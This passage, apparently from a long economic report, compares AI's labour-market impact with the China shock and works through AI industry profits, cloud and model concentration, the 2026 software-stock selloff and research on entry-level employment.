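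AI could do more harm than the China shock because it could displace workers faster. The China shock built up over nearly two decades, and local labour markets adjusted largely through generational change. More than half of the long-run fall in manufacturing employment came from young people not taking factory jobs, rather than from older workers leaving them. If a model replaces a skill within five years, most people with that skill will still be far from retirement. Companies can also start renting a model without waiting for a factory to be built, though reorganising work around it takes longer.

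China's government now shares this worry. On 23 October its State Council told local authorities to be careful about how widely and how fast they bring AI into labour-intensive industries. In *China's AI Jobs Problem*, Farquharson (2026) says such a clear official call to slow adoption is new, although Chinese policy still strongly favours spreading the technology.

Geography, however, may make losses from AI easier to recover from. Chinese competition hit hardest in the Southeast and Midwest, often in smaller cities and towns that depended on a few industries. Underwriters, lawyers and programmers tend to work in larger cities with many employers and plenty of graduates, and the 2021 study found milder damage in such places. Losses from AI may also be harder to see, because researchers would have no equivalent of the furniture town to compare with other places.

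Some places will be exceptions, such as a town with one big insurer or call centre. The decline of American coal mining shows what can happen to them, although trade did not cause it. Employment in the industry fell from 263,600 in 1979 to 80,400 in 2000 as production methods and the demand for energy changed. Twenty-six years after the decline began, the areas that relied most on coal still had lower employment rates than would otherwise be expected.

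The last question is whether workers can move to other places or jobs. Factory workers in exposed areas became less likely to leave, perhaps because they could not afford to or did not want to be far from their families. Young office workers have more options. *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths* (Gaur, 2026) uses LinkedIn profiles to model how people progress from one occupation to another. In the model, young people respond to automation by choosing different first jobs, which softens the effect on wages. Older workers, who are already well into their careers, can't adjust in this way. The model also shows that automating one occupation can lead to more automation further up the same career ladder.

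Autor does not seem to expect AI to be easy on the young either. In *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he warns young professionals about "the illusion of competence". The two shocks may also overlap. *The China Shock in the AI Era* (Huang, 2026) argues that Chinese manufacturing and AI could together strain economies on a massive scale, which would leave displaced workers with fewer other jobs to move into.

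### Who kept the money from the iPhone

Sofi accepts the comparison with globalisation but draws a conclusion from it that Nadella did not intend. Chinese labour received about 1 per cent of the price of an iPhone 7, while Apple kept 42 per cent. The factory was essential, but Apple controlled the phone's design, software and brand, and customers dealt with Apple. Sofi argues that if models become interchangeable they will resemble the factory, and that the cloud, where Microsoft is one of the largest providers, will resemble "the port that everyone else's work has to pass through".

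The percentages are correct and appear in *Smartphones* (2017), a chapter from the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency. *The guts of an Apple iPhone show exactly what Trump gets wrong* (Dedrick, Linden and Kraemer, 2019) estimates that China earned $8.46, including the value of a battery from a Chinese supplier, out of the phone's $237.45 factory cost. That is about 1.3 per cent of the $649 retail price, of which Apple's share was roughly $283.

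Apple's 42 per cent includes staff costs as well as profit. WIPO subtracted parts, assembly, licences and distribution from the price, but Apple still had to pay its engineers, designers, marketing staff and managers out of what was left. WIPO also had to estimate the cost of parts from reports by people who take phones apart, and these can miss discounts. An earlier breakdown in Wright's *Analyzing Apple Products* (2012) gave Apple 58.5 per cent and Chinese labour 1.8 per cent, but it had no separate category for distribution and retail, so WIPO's lower figure does not show that Apple's share fell.

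The basic point still holds, including for a Chinese phone. Huawei also kept 42 per cent of the price of its P9, and labour in China again received 1 per cent, so owning the design and the brand mattered more than being American.

Sofi's comparison of models with factories depends on how interchangeable the models are. Assemblers earn little because many companies can do the work, but some parts suppliers earn high margins. WIPO reports that Samsung, the dominant maker of displays and memory, earned margins of 60 per cent, while Micron, a smaller memory maker, earned 20 per cent. A company whose model no competitor could match would be more like Samsung than like an assembler, and could charge high prices.

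The comparison with a port has a different problem, which is that ports were also essential to the iPhone but did not take Apple's share of the money. To take such a share, a cloud provider would have to be much harder to replace than a port, and that depends on how difficult and expensive it is for customers to leave.

The company in Apple's position might instead be the insurer that designs its own product, knows its customers and buys whichever model is cheapest. Nadella recommends roughly this, so the iPhone example supports his advice better than Sofi acknowledges. The example is less encouraging for the insurer's staff. Dedrick and colleagues write that using China for assembly was good for the American economy, "if not for U.S. factory workers".

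## Is the money from AI going to a few firms?

Much of the money from AI does go to a few firms, but so far they are mostly not the ones Nadella warned about. Nvidia, which designs AI chips, makes enormous profits, and the biggest cloud companies make large ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have built up huge sales very quickly, yet both made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. (An operating profit or loss is what remains of a company's sales after its running costs, before interest and tax.)

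An insurer that uses Claude pays Anthropic, Anthropic rents computers from a cloud company such as Amazon, and Amazon buys chips from Nvidia. Part of the insurer's payment appears in the revenue of all three, so adding their revenues would count it three times. Profits are easier to compare because they exclude what each company paid its suppliers.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Layer | Revenue, $ billion | Operating profit, $ billion | Kept from each $100 of sales |
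|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (to 25 October) | Chips | 115.8 | 77.5 | $67 |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud | 46.0 | 17.8 | $39 |
| Microsoft Azure | Cloud | 33.2 | Not published | – |
| Google Cloud | Cloud | 30.7 | 11.1 | $36 |
| Anthropic | Models | 17.0 | −0.6 | −$3 |
| OpenAI (before pay in shares) | Models | 10.0 | −10.9 | −$109 |

### Chips

Nvidia earned $107.6 billion of its revenue from data centres, and its total sales were about double those of a year earlier. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 74.8 per cent, so it charged about four times what they cost to make. A company can rarely do that unless its customers lack a good alternative.

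Those customers are few and powerful. "Hyperscale" companies, which run the largest data centres, accounted for $60.1 billion of the data-centre revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). They can afford to design their own chips, and Google already does. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* that Google and the chip company Broadcom agreed in April to supply Anthropic with several gigawatts of computing power from Google's TPU chips. When Google puts its own chips in its own data centres, no sale takes place, so sales figures overstate Nvidia's share of AI computing.

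Nvidia also makes its profits before the buyers of its chips earn the money from AI users. It records a sale when it delivers a chip, while the buyer spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chip. Today's chip profits therefore depend on how much the cloud companies expect to be able to charge for AI later. If they have guessed too high, they will be left with the chips and Nvidia will lose future orders. Nvidia is taking a similar gamble through its commitments to its own suppliers, which rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter.

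### Cloud computing

Synergy Research Group, a market-research company, estimates that businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55 per cent more than a year earlier. Its estimates, reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), give Amazon 26 per cent of that spending, Microsoft 19 and Google 16, with no other provider above 4. A year earlier the three leaders had 29, 20 and 13 per cent. Their combined share has barely changed, but Google has been catching up with the other two.

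These shares cover all cloud infrastructure, including uses unrelated to AI, such as storing payroll records. Cloud providers and model developers also overlap. Synergy now lists Anthropic as a cloud provider with 2 per cent of the market, or roughly $3.4 billion. That is only a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, so Synergy evidently doesn't count most of what the company sells as cloud infrastructure.

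Amazon and Google both keep more than a third of their cloud revenue as operating profit, and Google's cloud profit has tripled in a year. Microsoft does not say how much profit Azure earned. The $40.6 billion that Haranas (2026) lists for Azure in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* is more than Azure's entire revenue, because it is the profit of a wider part of Microsoft called Agents and Infrastructure.

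Amazon and Google also don't say how much of their cloud profit comes from AI. That share is hard to separate from the rest even in principle. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon Web Services, says customers want AI to run close to their data, most of which is already on Amazon's computers, and that AI work "pull[s] the rest of the business along". If he is right, Amazon earns some of its profit from ordinary storage because of AI.

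### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, took the figures from the securities filing the company made on 2 November as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter.

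Some headlines report a much larger loss. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) put Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of the year at $104 billion. But $94 billion of that came from financing agreements, mainly convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the right to exchange loans for its shares, and accountants record that increase as a loss, even though no money has left the company.

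The operating loss is a better guide, but it also depends on which costs are counted. It includes a non-cash charge of about $2 billion for matching employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8 per cent of revenue. Anthropic's preferred figure, an "adjusted" margin of 15 per cent, also leaves out what it pays employees in shares. That is a real cost, because new shares reduce the portion of the company that other shareholders own.

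Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable and points to a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Sacra, a firm that researches companies for investors, puts the figure for the year through September at $6.6 billion in its profile *Anthropic*. Anthropic seems to be roughly breaking even. That is impressive for a company growing this fast, but Amazon's cloud business earns far more on each dollar of sales.

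OpenAI is far from breaking even. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, almost 50 per cent more than in the second, while its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. It therefore spent $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $2.50 in the previous quarter. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which relays a report by *The Wall Street Journal*. With that pay included, the loss was $13.5 billion.

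The revenue gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is probably smaller than it looks. Anthropic counts everything customers pay for Claude through its cloud partners, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic would report $100 in revenue and $20 in costs, while OpenAI might report $80 in revenue. The choice of method doesn't affect profit.

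### Why the sales have not become profits

In economics, value capture is the share of a product's value that its seller keeps as profit. Anthropic has won customers, but it spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58% of its revenue. About $5 billion of that went on computing power it had to rent at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked a year or more ahead.

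OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, and close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, according to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI's accounts became public through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the *Financial Times* verified them. OpenAI thus probably paid Microsoft more that year than it received from all its own customers.

The model companies have committed more money to their suppliers. Anthropic has agreed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. It has to pay about $70 billion of this within a year and roughly half the total before 2031. Deutscher reports that Google and Broadcom account for nearly a third, and that Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX each have agreements worth more than $100 billion.

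Customers have made no comparable promises to Anthropic. At the end of September, its customer contracts covered only $13.8 billion of future revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) warns that this mismatch could squeeze its margins badly if demand slows, since suppliers would still expect payment.

If demand keeps growing, though, Anthropic can replace expensive short-term computing with the cheaper capacity it has booked, and its profits could rise quickly. Investors appear to expect this. In May they valued the company at $965 billion, which would make little sense unless they thought it would eventually earn tens of billions a year. Today's losses are good evidence that model companies are not yet taking everyone else's profits, but they could be doing so in five years.

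### Prices and open-weight models

Whether the money goes to a few firms will depend a good deal on how easily customers can get the same ability elsewhere. Anthropic says price reductions on new models and contractual discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, a little over 3 per cent of what it would otherwise have earned. Nolan suggests Anthropic may have made these reductions because competitors cut their prices. OpenAI has been cutting its prices aggressively to win business customers.

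The price of a given level of ability will have fallen further than this. Suppose that in January only the best model can check an insurance claim reliably, and it costs $10 per million tokens. By December a smaller model can do the same job for $2. The price of checking claims has fallen by 80 per cent, even if the best model, which can now do more, still costs $10.

Anthropic's own list prices have a similar spread. A million tokens of output cost $10 from Sonnet 5.5, $20 from Opus 5.5 and $50 from Fable 5.1, according to Sacra. An insurer with simple work can choose the cheapest model, but Anthropic can evidently charge a high premium for its more capable ones. List prices don't reflect discounts or how many tokens a job uses. An AI agent that reads files, runs tests and checks its own work may use so many tokens that the customer's bill rises even as the price per token falls.

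Customers do switch AI suppliers. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a similar decision by one of them would hurt its revenue. But its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, which suggests that most were not about to leave.

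The stronger long-run pressure on prices may come from open-weight models, because any company with suitable computers can run one and sell access to it. When several do, they compete on price, like the five sellers in the insurance example. The best open-weight models are still some months behind the leading proprietary ones, although Nolan reported in July that the gap was closing. If the lag is six months, the maker of a new model has about six months before anyone can offer the same abilities for less. After that, it can charge a premium only to customers who need something better. An insurer sorting routine claims may not need a better model for a long time, while a software company may always want the newest one.

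It is less clear how much business these models have won. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for developers, said in July that open models made up 29 per cent of the traffic through its AI gateway, a service that passes requests to many models. Developers who use a gateway have chosen a tool that makes switching easy, so they may be keener on open models than most companies are. The figure also excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and those that run open models on their own machines.

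Open models' share of spending could be much smaller than their share of traffic. If Vercel's figure counts tokens, and open models cost a fifth as much per token as the others, then 29 per cent of the traffic would bring in less than 8 per cent of the spending. Proprietary sellers would lose little revenue, but their bargaining position could still weaken, since a customer who can credibly threaten to switch may get a discount without switching.

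OpenRouter, another service that gives developers access to many models, publishes weekly rankings of models by tokens used. In mid-August, OpenAI's cheap GPT-5.6 Luna came third and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came ninth, yet Anthropic reported far more revenue than OpenAI that quarter. OpenRouter cautions that token counts don't directly measure requests, users or spending.

Companies have reasons besides cost to use open models. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, told Nolan that companies wanted to know more about the technology they were building into their products. When the American government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable 5, some companies considered spreading their work across several suppliers. Amazon would gain from a shift to open models because it rents out the computers they run on.

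### The concentration index

Competition authorities often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI. To calculate it, one squares each company's percentage share and adds up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A market with a single seller scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with ten equal sellers scores 1,000. Squaring gives large sellers extra weight, so if one of the ten has 91 per cent of the market and the other nine have 1 per cent each, the score is 8,290.

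Sofi gives cloud shares of 28 per cent for Amazon, 21 for Microsoft, 14 for Google and 4 for Oracle:

28² + 21² + 14² + 4² = 784 + 441 + 196 + 16 = 1,437

The remaining 33 per cent belongs to smaller companies. If none of them is bigger than Oracle, they can add at most 129 points, so the full index lies between 1,437 and 1,566. Synergy's newer market shares, which include a dozen companies with about 1 per cent each, give an index of about 1,360. The index has fallen because Amazon, the largest company, dropped from 29 to 26 per cent over the year. That took off 165 points, while Google's rise from 13 to 16 per cent added only 87.

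In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. They presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800. The 2010 guidelines drew the line at 2,500, so the exact number is a matter of judgment. Merging two companies with shares of *a* and *b* percent raises the index by 2*ab*. If Google bought Oracle's cloud business, for example, the index would rise by 2 × 16 × 4 = 128 points to about 1,490, still below the threshold.

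The cloud market is therefore only moderately concentrated by this standard, but customers may have less choice than one would expect from the number. An American hospital is unlikely to store its records with Alibaba, which has 4 per cent of the world market. Microsoft has also told investors that demand for AI computing on Azure exceeds what it can supply. When a provider is short of capacity, customers can't easily use a rival's offer to bargain with it.

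For models, sales give a rough estimate. Anthropic and OpenAI had revenues of $17 billion and $10 billion in the third quarter. If all other sellers, including Google, took in another $10 billion, Anthropic's share would be 46 per cent and OpenAI's 27 per cent. Those two shares alone would give an index of about 2,840. If Google made all the other sales, the index would be about 3,570.

The other sellers' revenue is uncertain, partly because Google does not report Gemini's sales separately. But the index would fall to 1,800 only if they sold more than $19 billion of AI a quarter, which is more than Anthropic sells, and if those sales were spread among many small companies. The different ways of counting partner sales do not change the result much either. Cutting Anthropic's revenue by a fifth lowers the lower estimate to about 2,520, still well above the 1,800 threshold.

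These revenues include what consumers pay for chatbots as well as what companies pay. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has said that business customers provide a little over half of its revenue. Anthropic earns most of its money from usage charges, paid mainly by businesses and developers. If only business revenue were counted, Anthropic's share would probably be larger, and the index might well be higher.

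In chips, if Nvidia's share were more than about 42 per cent, that alone would put the index above 1,800. For its share to be lower, other suppliers would together have to sell more than $146 billion of data-centre equipment a quarter, over a third more than Nvidia does. This is very unlikely, so chips are almost certainly highly concentrated too, and probably the most concentrated of the three layers.

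### How well this fits Nadella's picture

Chips are also by far the most profitable layer. Nvidia made more than twice as much in the quarter as Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses combined. Nadella is right that a few companies dominate the sale of frontier models, but they don't keep most of the money. A large part of it goes to cloud and chip companies, including Microsoft.

A concentration index for a single layer, such as models or clouds, also fails to show how far some companies reach across layers. Google designs AI chips, has 16 per cent of the cloud market and sells Gemini. It is also an investor in Anthropic and one of its largest suppliers of computing, so it stands to gain from Claude's success even when Claude beats Gemini.

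In March 2025 Nadella was less worried about the model companies. "The models are getting commoditized," he said, and he expected the value to lie in products and the systems around them. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of "a small number of AI systems"* suggests that his June warning makes most sense if commoditization has been slower than he hoped. The figures fit that reading fairly well. Price cuts and open-weight models are pressuring the leading sellers, but Anthropic could still increase its sales twelvefold in a year while charging high prices for its best models.

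These companies' accounts record only what they receive, so they can't show what share of AI's value any of them captures. The consulting firm PwC reports using Claude to shorten an underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. Anthropic's revenue includes the fee for that work, but none of these figures include the value of the faster process to the insurer and its customers, which could be many times the fee or barely more.

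## Has AI begun to hollow out any industry?

AI has not clearly hollowed out any industry so far. Software sales have kept growing, though investors feared most for that industry. The clearest losses have fallen on some groups of workers, especially young programmers and customer-service staff, and on a minority of software companies.

### What would count as hollowing out

Nadella never defined "hollow out". A reasonable test is whether an industry's revenue, profit, employment or number of new companies entering has fallen by more than the business cycle explains, and the lost value has gone to AI providers. Publishers that lose advertising because of a recession would not count.

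The phrase also doesn't distinguish between three outcomes: workers lose, companies lose, and customers gain from lower prices. Suppose a translation agency charges $100 for a document and pays a translator $70. AI then writes the first draft, and the agency pays the translator $20 to check it.

| Where the $100 goes | Translator | Agency | AI provider | Customer saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
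| The agency keeps its old price | 20 | 79 | 1 | 0 |
| Agencies compete on price | 20 | 19 | 1 | 60 |
| A single AI provider sets its fee | 20 | 30 | 50 | 0 |

The translator loses $50 in every case, so job losses alone can't show who gained. Only the last row resembles Nadella's warning.

A fall in share prices doesn't meet the test either, because share prices reflect what investors expect to happen. Early in 2026 investors were paying 18 times the next year's expected earnings for a group of software companies tracked by Morgan Stanley, compared with an average of more than 55 times over the previous decade, according to The Decoder's *Software stocks see worst start to year since 2022*. At those multiples, the share price of a company expected to earn $1 a share would fall from $55 to $18 even if the company lost no customers.

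### The panic over software shares

The companies whose shares fell most sell software as a service (SaaS), meaning subscriptions to programs that run over the web. On 12 January Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, an agent for professional work, and on 30 January it released 11 plugins, each for a different white-collar job. An index of software shares lost 25 per cent between 12 January and 23 February, according to *Claude Cowork plugins trigger a SaaS stock selloff*. A strategist at the investment firm Jefferies called the selloff the "SaaSpocalypse".

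The legal tool caused much of the damage. Anthropic said the tool would help in-house lawyers review contracts and sort non-disclosure agreements faster. The announcement was four paragraphs long, as 卜 noted in *“SaaS末日”幸存者数量惊人！AI冲击七个月后，大量软件公司正在强势复苏*.

Investors feared that AI companies might sell substitutes for existing software, that customers might use AI to write their own, and that one agent might do the work of several employees who each needed a subscription. They probably had reasons to sell besides the launches. PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Enterprise SaaS Public Comp Sheet and Valuation Guide* had already forecast that growth would slow again in 2026, with the median company's growth barely reaching double digits.

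The S&P 500 software and services index lost more than 26 per cent from late January to its low in April. By 6 October it was up 5 per cent for the year, according to *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026). By then, analysts had raised their forecast of the sector's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8 per cent in March to 20.6 per cent.

The recovery looks weaker if every company counts equally. An index of 153 business-software companies fell 23.8 per cent by 10 April and had risen 25 per cent from its low by 10 November, according to 钛媒体's *2026企业软件AI发展趋势报告* (2026). An investment of $100 in the index would have fallen to about $76 and then recovered to about $95.

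Some software companies' shares had not recovered by late November. Salesforce, which makes software for managing customer relationships, and Adobe were both down more than 30 per cent for the year, and the tax-software company Intuit was down 58 per cent. Two cybersecurity companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, had gained 72 and 89 per cent. These figures come from *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي* (هيربرت, 2026), a *Financial Times* article published in Arabic. By late November investors were dumping chip shares instead, and a Deutsche Bank strategist compared the mood to the one about software six to nine months earlier.

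Investors seem to be separating companies whose products are hard to copy from the rest. Airtable, whose product is essentially an elaborate spreadsheet, sold itself for $2.25 billion, down from a valuation of $11.7 billion in 2021. Its revenue was still growing by about 20 per cent a year, so the lower price reflects doubts about its future, and perhaps a generous valuation in 2021.

### What software companies went on to sell

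American software publishers took in $169.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 13.6 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Total Revenue for 5112* (2026). Revenue grew by between 3.0 and 3.6 per cent each quarter over that year. The figures are not adjusted for inflation and stop in March, too early to show the effect of tools released in January.

Three companies reported more recent results on 2 December, and they differed widely. The figures are from 刘 (2026), in *AI软件股冰火两重天，华尔街担忧SaaS被颠覆*.

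| Latest quarter | What it sells | Revenue, $ million | Change in a year | Largest share move that evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake | Data storage and analysis | 1,740 | +43% | Over +10% |
| Salesforce | Customer-relationship software | 11,630 | +13% | Over −10% |
| C3.ai | AI applications for businesses | 53 | −29% | Over −18% |

Part of Salesforce's growth came from buying Informatica, a data-management company. Excluding Informatica, its revenue grew by about 9 per cent, up from 6.4 per cent in the previous quarter. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) gives an operating margin of 22.8 per cent, up from 21.3 per cent a year earlier, which implies that operating profit rose by about a fifth. But net income fell 2.5 per cent, operating cash flow fell 29 per cent, and the company expects revenue to grow by only 8 to 10 per cent next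 quarter. Salesforce is growing more slowly than it once did, but it has not been hollowed out.

Little of Salesforce's money has moved to AI providers. TMTPost (钛媒体) reports that Salesforce expects to pay Anthropic about $300 million for tokens this year, or about 0.65% of its forecast revenue of just over $46 billion. Salesforce also owns a stake in Anthropic.

*The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques et al., 2026) argues, contrary to what investors believed, that AI models are becoming interchangeable, while AI agents need the customer records inside Salesforce to do their work. Agentforce, Salesforce's own agent product, reached $1.5 billion in annual recurring revenue within 18 months of launch. That is good evidence of demand, though some of that revenue may replace subscriptions Salesforce would otherwise have sold.

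Snowflake is growing fast but keeping less of each dollar of product revenue. Its product gross margin fell from 76 to 72.6 per cent in a year, which the company attributes partly to lower-margin AI work. On quarterly product revenue of $1.68 billion, the drop amounts to about $57 million. Snowflake has also promised to spend several billion dollars on Microsoft's Azure over roughly five years.

C3.ai comes closest to being a company hollowed out by AI. It withdrew its forecast for the year and folded its older applications into a tool that helps customers build their own. But it was one small company that had sold AI from the start, and its bad year may have had more to do with its management than with Anthropic.

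Surveys of buyers suggest that AI is mostly adding to what companies spend on software. In a September survey by Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, 55 per cent of new AI spending came from new budgets and 22 per cent from existing software budgets. Of those 22 points, 13 went to existing suppliers for upgrades and 9 to AI start-ups, according to TMTPost (钛媒体).

New companies are also entering the industry. Cognition, which makes an AI programmer, increased its annualised revenue from $492 million to $1 billion in four months. Such companies may take customers from older software companies, but an industry that attracts them is not being hollowed out.

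The danger may lie further ahead. The research firm Gartner estimates that AI agents could disrupt up to $234 billion of annual spending on business applications by 2030, about a fifth of the total. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told Jose that the real test could come in the second half of 2027, when more data centres are running and AI coding is a bigger threat.

### Nadella on whether software is dead

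Ben Thompson of Stratechery asked Nadella this question in their June interview. Nadella answered, "I think software is alive," but he thought companies would have to rebuild it for agents and charge for it differently.

Nadella said a typical business application has three parts: a store of data, the rules for using it, and the screens that people see. Companies had sold these as a single product. Under the name Work IQ, Microsoft has now opened the database beneath its office software to AI agents, which can query it without a person opening Word or Outlook. He said customers were "falling in love" with a database that few of them had known existed.

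He expects companies to charge a fee per user, which helps customers budget, plus a fee based on how much agents use. Suppose a company pays $150 a month for each of 100 support workers. If agents let it manage with 40 workers, the software seller's income falls from $15,000 to $6,000 a month. The seller could make up the difference with $9,000 in usage fees. But if it must pay an AI provider $3,000 for the agents' tokens, it ends up $3,000 worse off on the same revenue.

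Nadella acknowledged that there is now "real marginal cost to software", whereas serving an extra user once cost almost nothing. He was optimistic because of Microsoft's move to the cloud. He had worried that the company would merely sell the same servers in another form, but it found many customers who had never bought a server. Agents may likewise expand the market by using far more software than people do.

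His answer is in some tension with his June essay. If software companies can survive by opening up their data and changing their prices, other industries might adapt too. But software companies have an advantage because they can sell the same agents that threaten their business.

### AI companies as direct competitors

Anthropic's Claude for Legal and OpenAI's Codex for Legal are putting pressure on legal software specialists such as Harvey, Legora and Clio, according to MBI Deep Dives' *Defending the Enterprise Castle from the Model Layer*. Yet Legora's annual recurring revenue grew from $100 million to more than $200 million within six months. The competition may still be holding down Legora's prices or profits.

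Legal work itself seems to be changing slowly. BetterCloud, which sells tools for managing software, found that 10 per cent of legal departments were using or testing autonomous AI agents, compared with 84 per cent of IT departments. Legal departments may be more cautious because a mistake in a contract can be expensive and someone has to take responsibility for it.

The IT services industry may be more exposed than law or software. Its companies install and adapt business software, and they charge largely for their employees' time. In a Jefferies survey in March, 71 per cent of chief information officers named IT services among the areas most likely to face large cuts to make room for AI, while only 12 per cent named back-office software.

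Anthropic and OpenAI have also set up joint ventures to sell such services, which MBI Deep Dives compares to consulting. If these ventures win the work that the older companies lose, money will have shifted toward the AI firms, much as Nadella fears.

AI could also reduce the work each project needs. 钛媒体 expects it to shorten the design and building stage of a large accounting or supply-chain system from six to nine months down to two or three. Customers billed for a third of the time would save money, but installers would lose income unless lower prices brought in many more customers. Infosys and TCS, two of the largest installers, now get about a tenth of their revenue from AI-related work, roughly double the share of a few quarters ago. That work could offset some of the losses, but its share of revenue doesn't show whether total revenue is rising or falling.

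### Customer support and writing

The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell by 130,180, or 4.8 per cent, in the year to May 2025, according to the Daily Herald, using Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. The number of secretaries outside medicine, law and executive offices fell by 1.8 per cent. Support work is well suited to AI because many questions are repetitive and a person can step in when the answer is wrong. However, companies had been moving support to websites and to cheaper countries for years, and the figures don't show how much of the decline AI caused.

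The count also doesn't show who kept the savings. At an assumed cost of $45,000 a worker, 130,180 jobs represent almost $5.9 billion a year. Sierra, a leading seller of AI support agents, had annual recurring revenue of just over $400 million in October 2026, more than a year later. Even if AI had replaced all those workers, Sierra's revenue would equal about 7 per cent of that $5.9 billion. Other AI companies would take some of the rest, but most of it would probably stay with employers or go to their customers.

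Bloomberry's *What impact is AI having on the job market?* found that job listings for writers fell by 28 per cent in 2025, while all listings fell by 8 per cent. That left about 22 per cent fewer listings for writers than if they had fallen at the same rate as the market. Listings for computer graphic artists fell by 33 per cent, though those for creative leaders held up fairly well. Listings measure new hiring, so they can fall sharply while most people in an occupation keep their jobs.

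The wider American information sector, which includes software, publishing and broadcasting, lost 23,000 jobs in August 2026, compared with an average of 8,000 a month over the previous year, according to HCAMag's *Tech's jobs recession isn't over, and August's data proves it* (2026). The rest of that month's jobs report was unexpectedly strong, so a general downturn probably doesn't explain the losses. If software revenue kept rising at its earlier pace, some of these companies were selling more with fewer people, which hurts workers but not the companies.

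### Young workers and AI

The best-known evidence on entry-level jobs comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* They used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, and grouped occupations by how much of their work AI could do. In simplified form, their model is:

log(jobs) = usual level for this group at this company + effect of this month on the whole company + effect of this month on all jobs with this exposure to AI

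The middle term removes anything that affects a whole company, such as higher interest rates or a lost contract, leaving the difference between more and less exposed jobs at the same company. After late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. For example, if a company's least exposed jobs for young people grew from 100 to 110, its most exposed would have shrunk from 100 to about 96. Older workers in the same occupations saw no comparable fall.

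Many technology companies hired too many young programmers during the pandemic, and the statistical model can't fully control for a change that affects only that group. The three economists found similar results when they left out technology companies, which makes overhiring a less convincing explanation for the decline. The timing still casts some doubt on AI as the cause, since the decline began when AI models were far less capable than they are today.

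In Denmark, by contrast, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had an average effect close to zero on earnings and hours (*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, 2025). They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with non-users, before and after ChatGPT appeared, and could rule out average changes larger than 1 per cent.

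Both results could be right, because an average across workers of all ages can hide a fall in hiring among the youngest. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), a third study, by Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, covers 62 million workers at 285,000 American companies. It found that junior employment also declined at companies that adopted generative AI compared with those that did not, mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing more. Companies that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring, so the study is stronger evidence that the decline happened than that AI caused it.

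All three studies rely on data from before the agents of 2026, so the Danish result in particular offers little reassurance about what those agents will do. Newer figures from the Stanford AI Index, as reported in Tech Jacks Solutions' *What the Developer Employment Drop Means for Hiring Teams*, show that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 per cent since 2024. Some of the wider slowdown in programmers' employment comes from weakness in the industries that employ them, but a substantial part is specific to the occupation. AI is a plausible cause of that part, though other changes in how companies organise programming could contribute.

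A shortage of junior jobs could eventually hurt companies too. An insurer that stops hiring trainee underwriters saves money now, but in ten years it may have few experienced underwriters to correct the AI model's mistakes.

### The economists' statement

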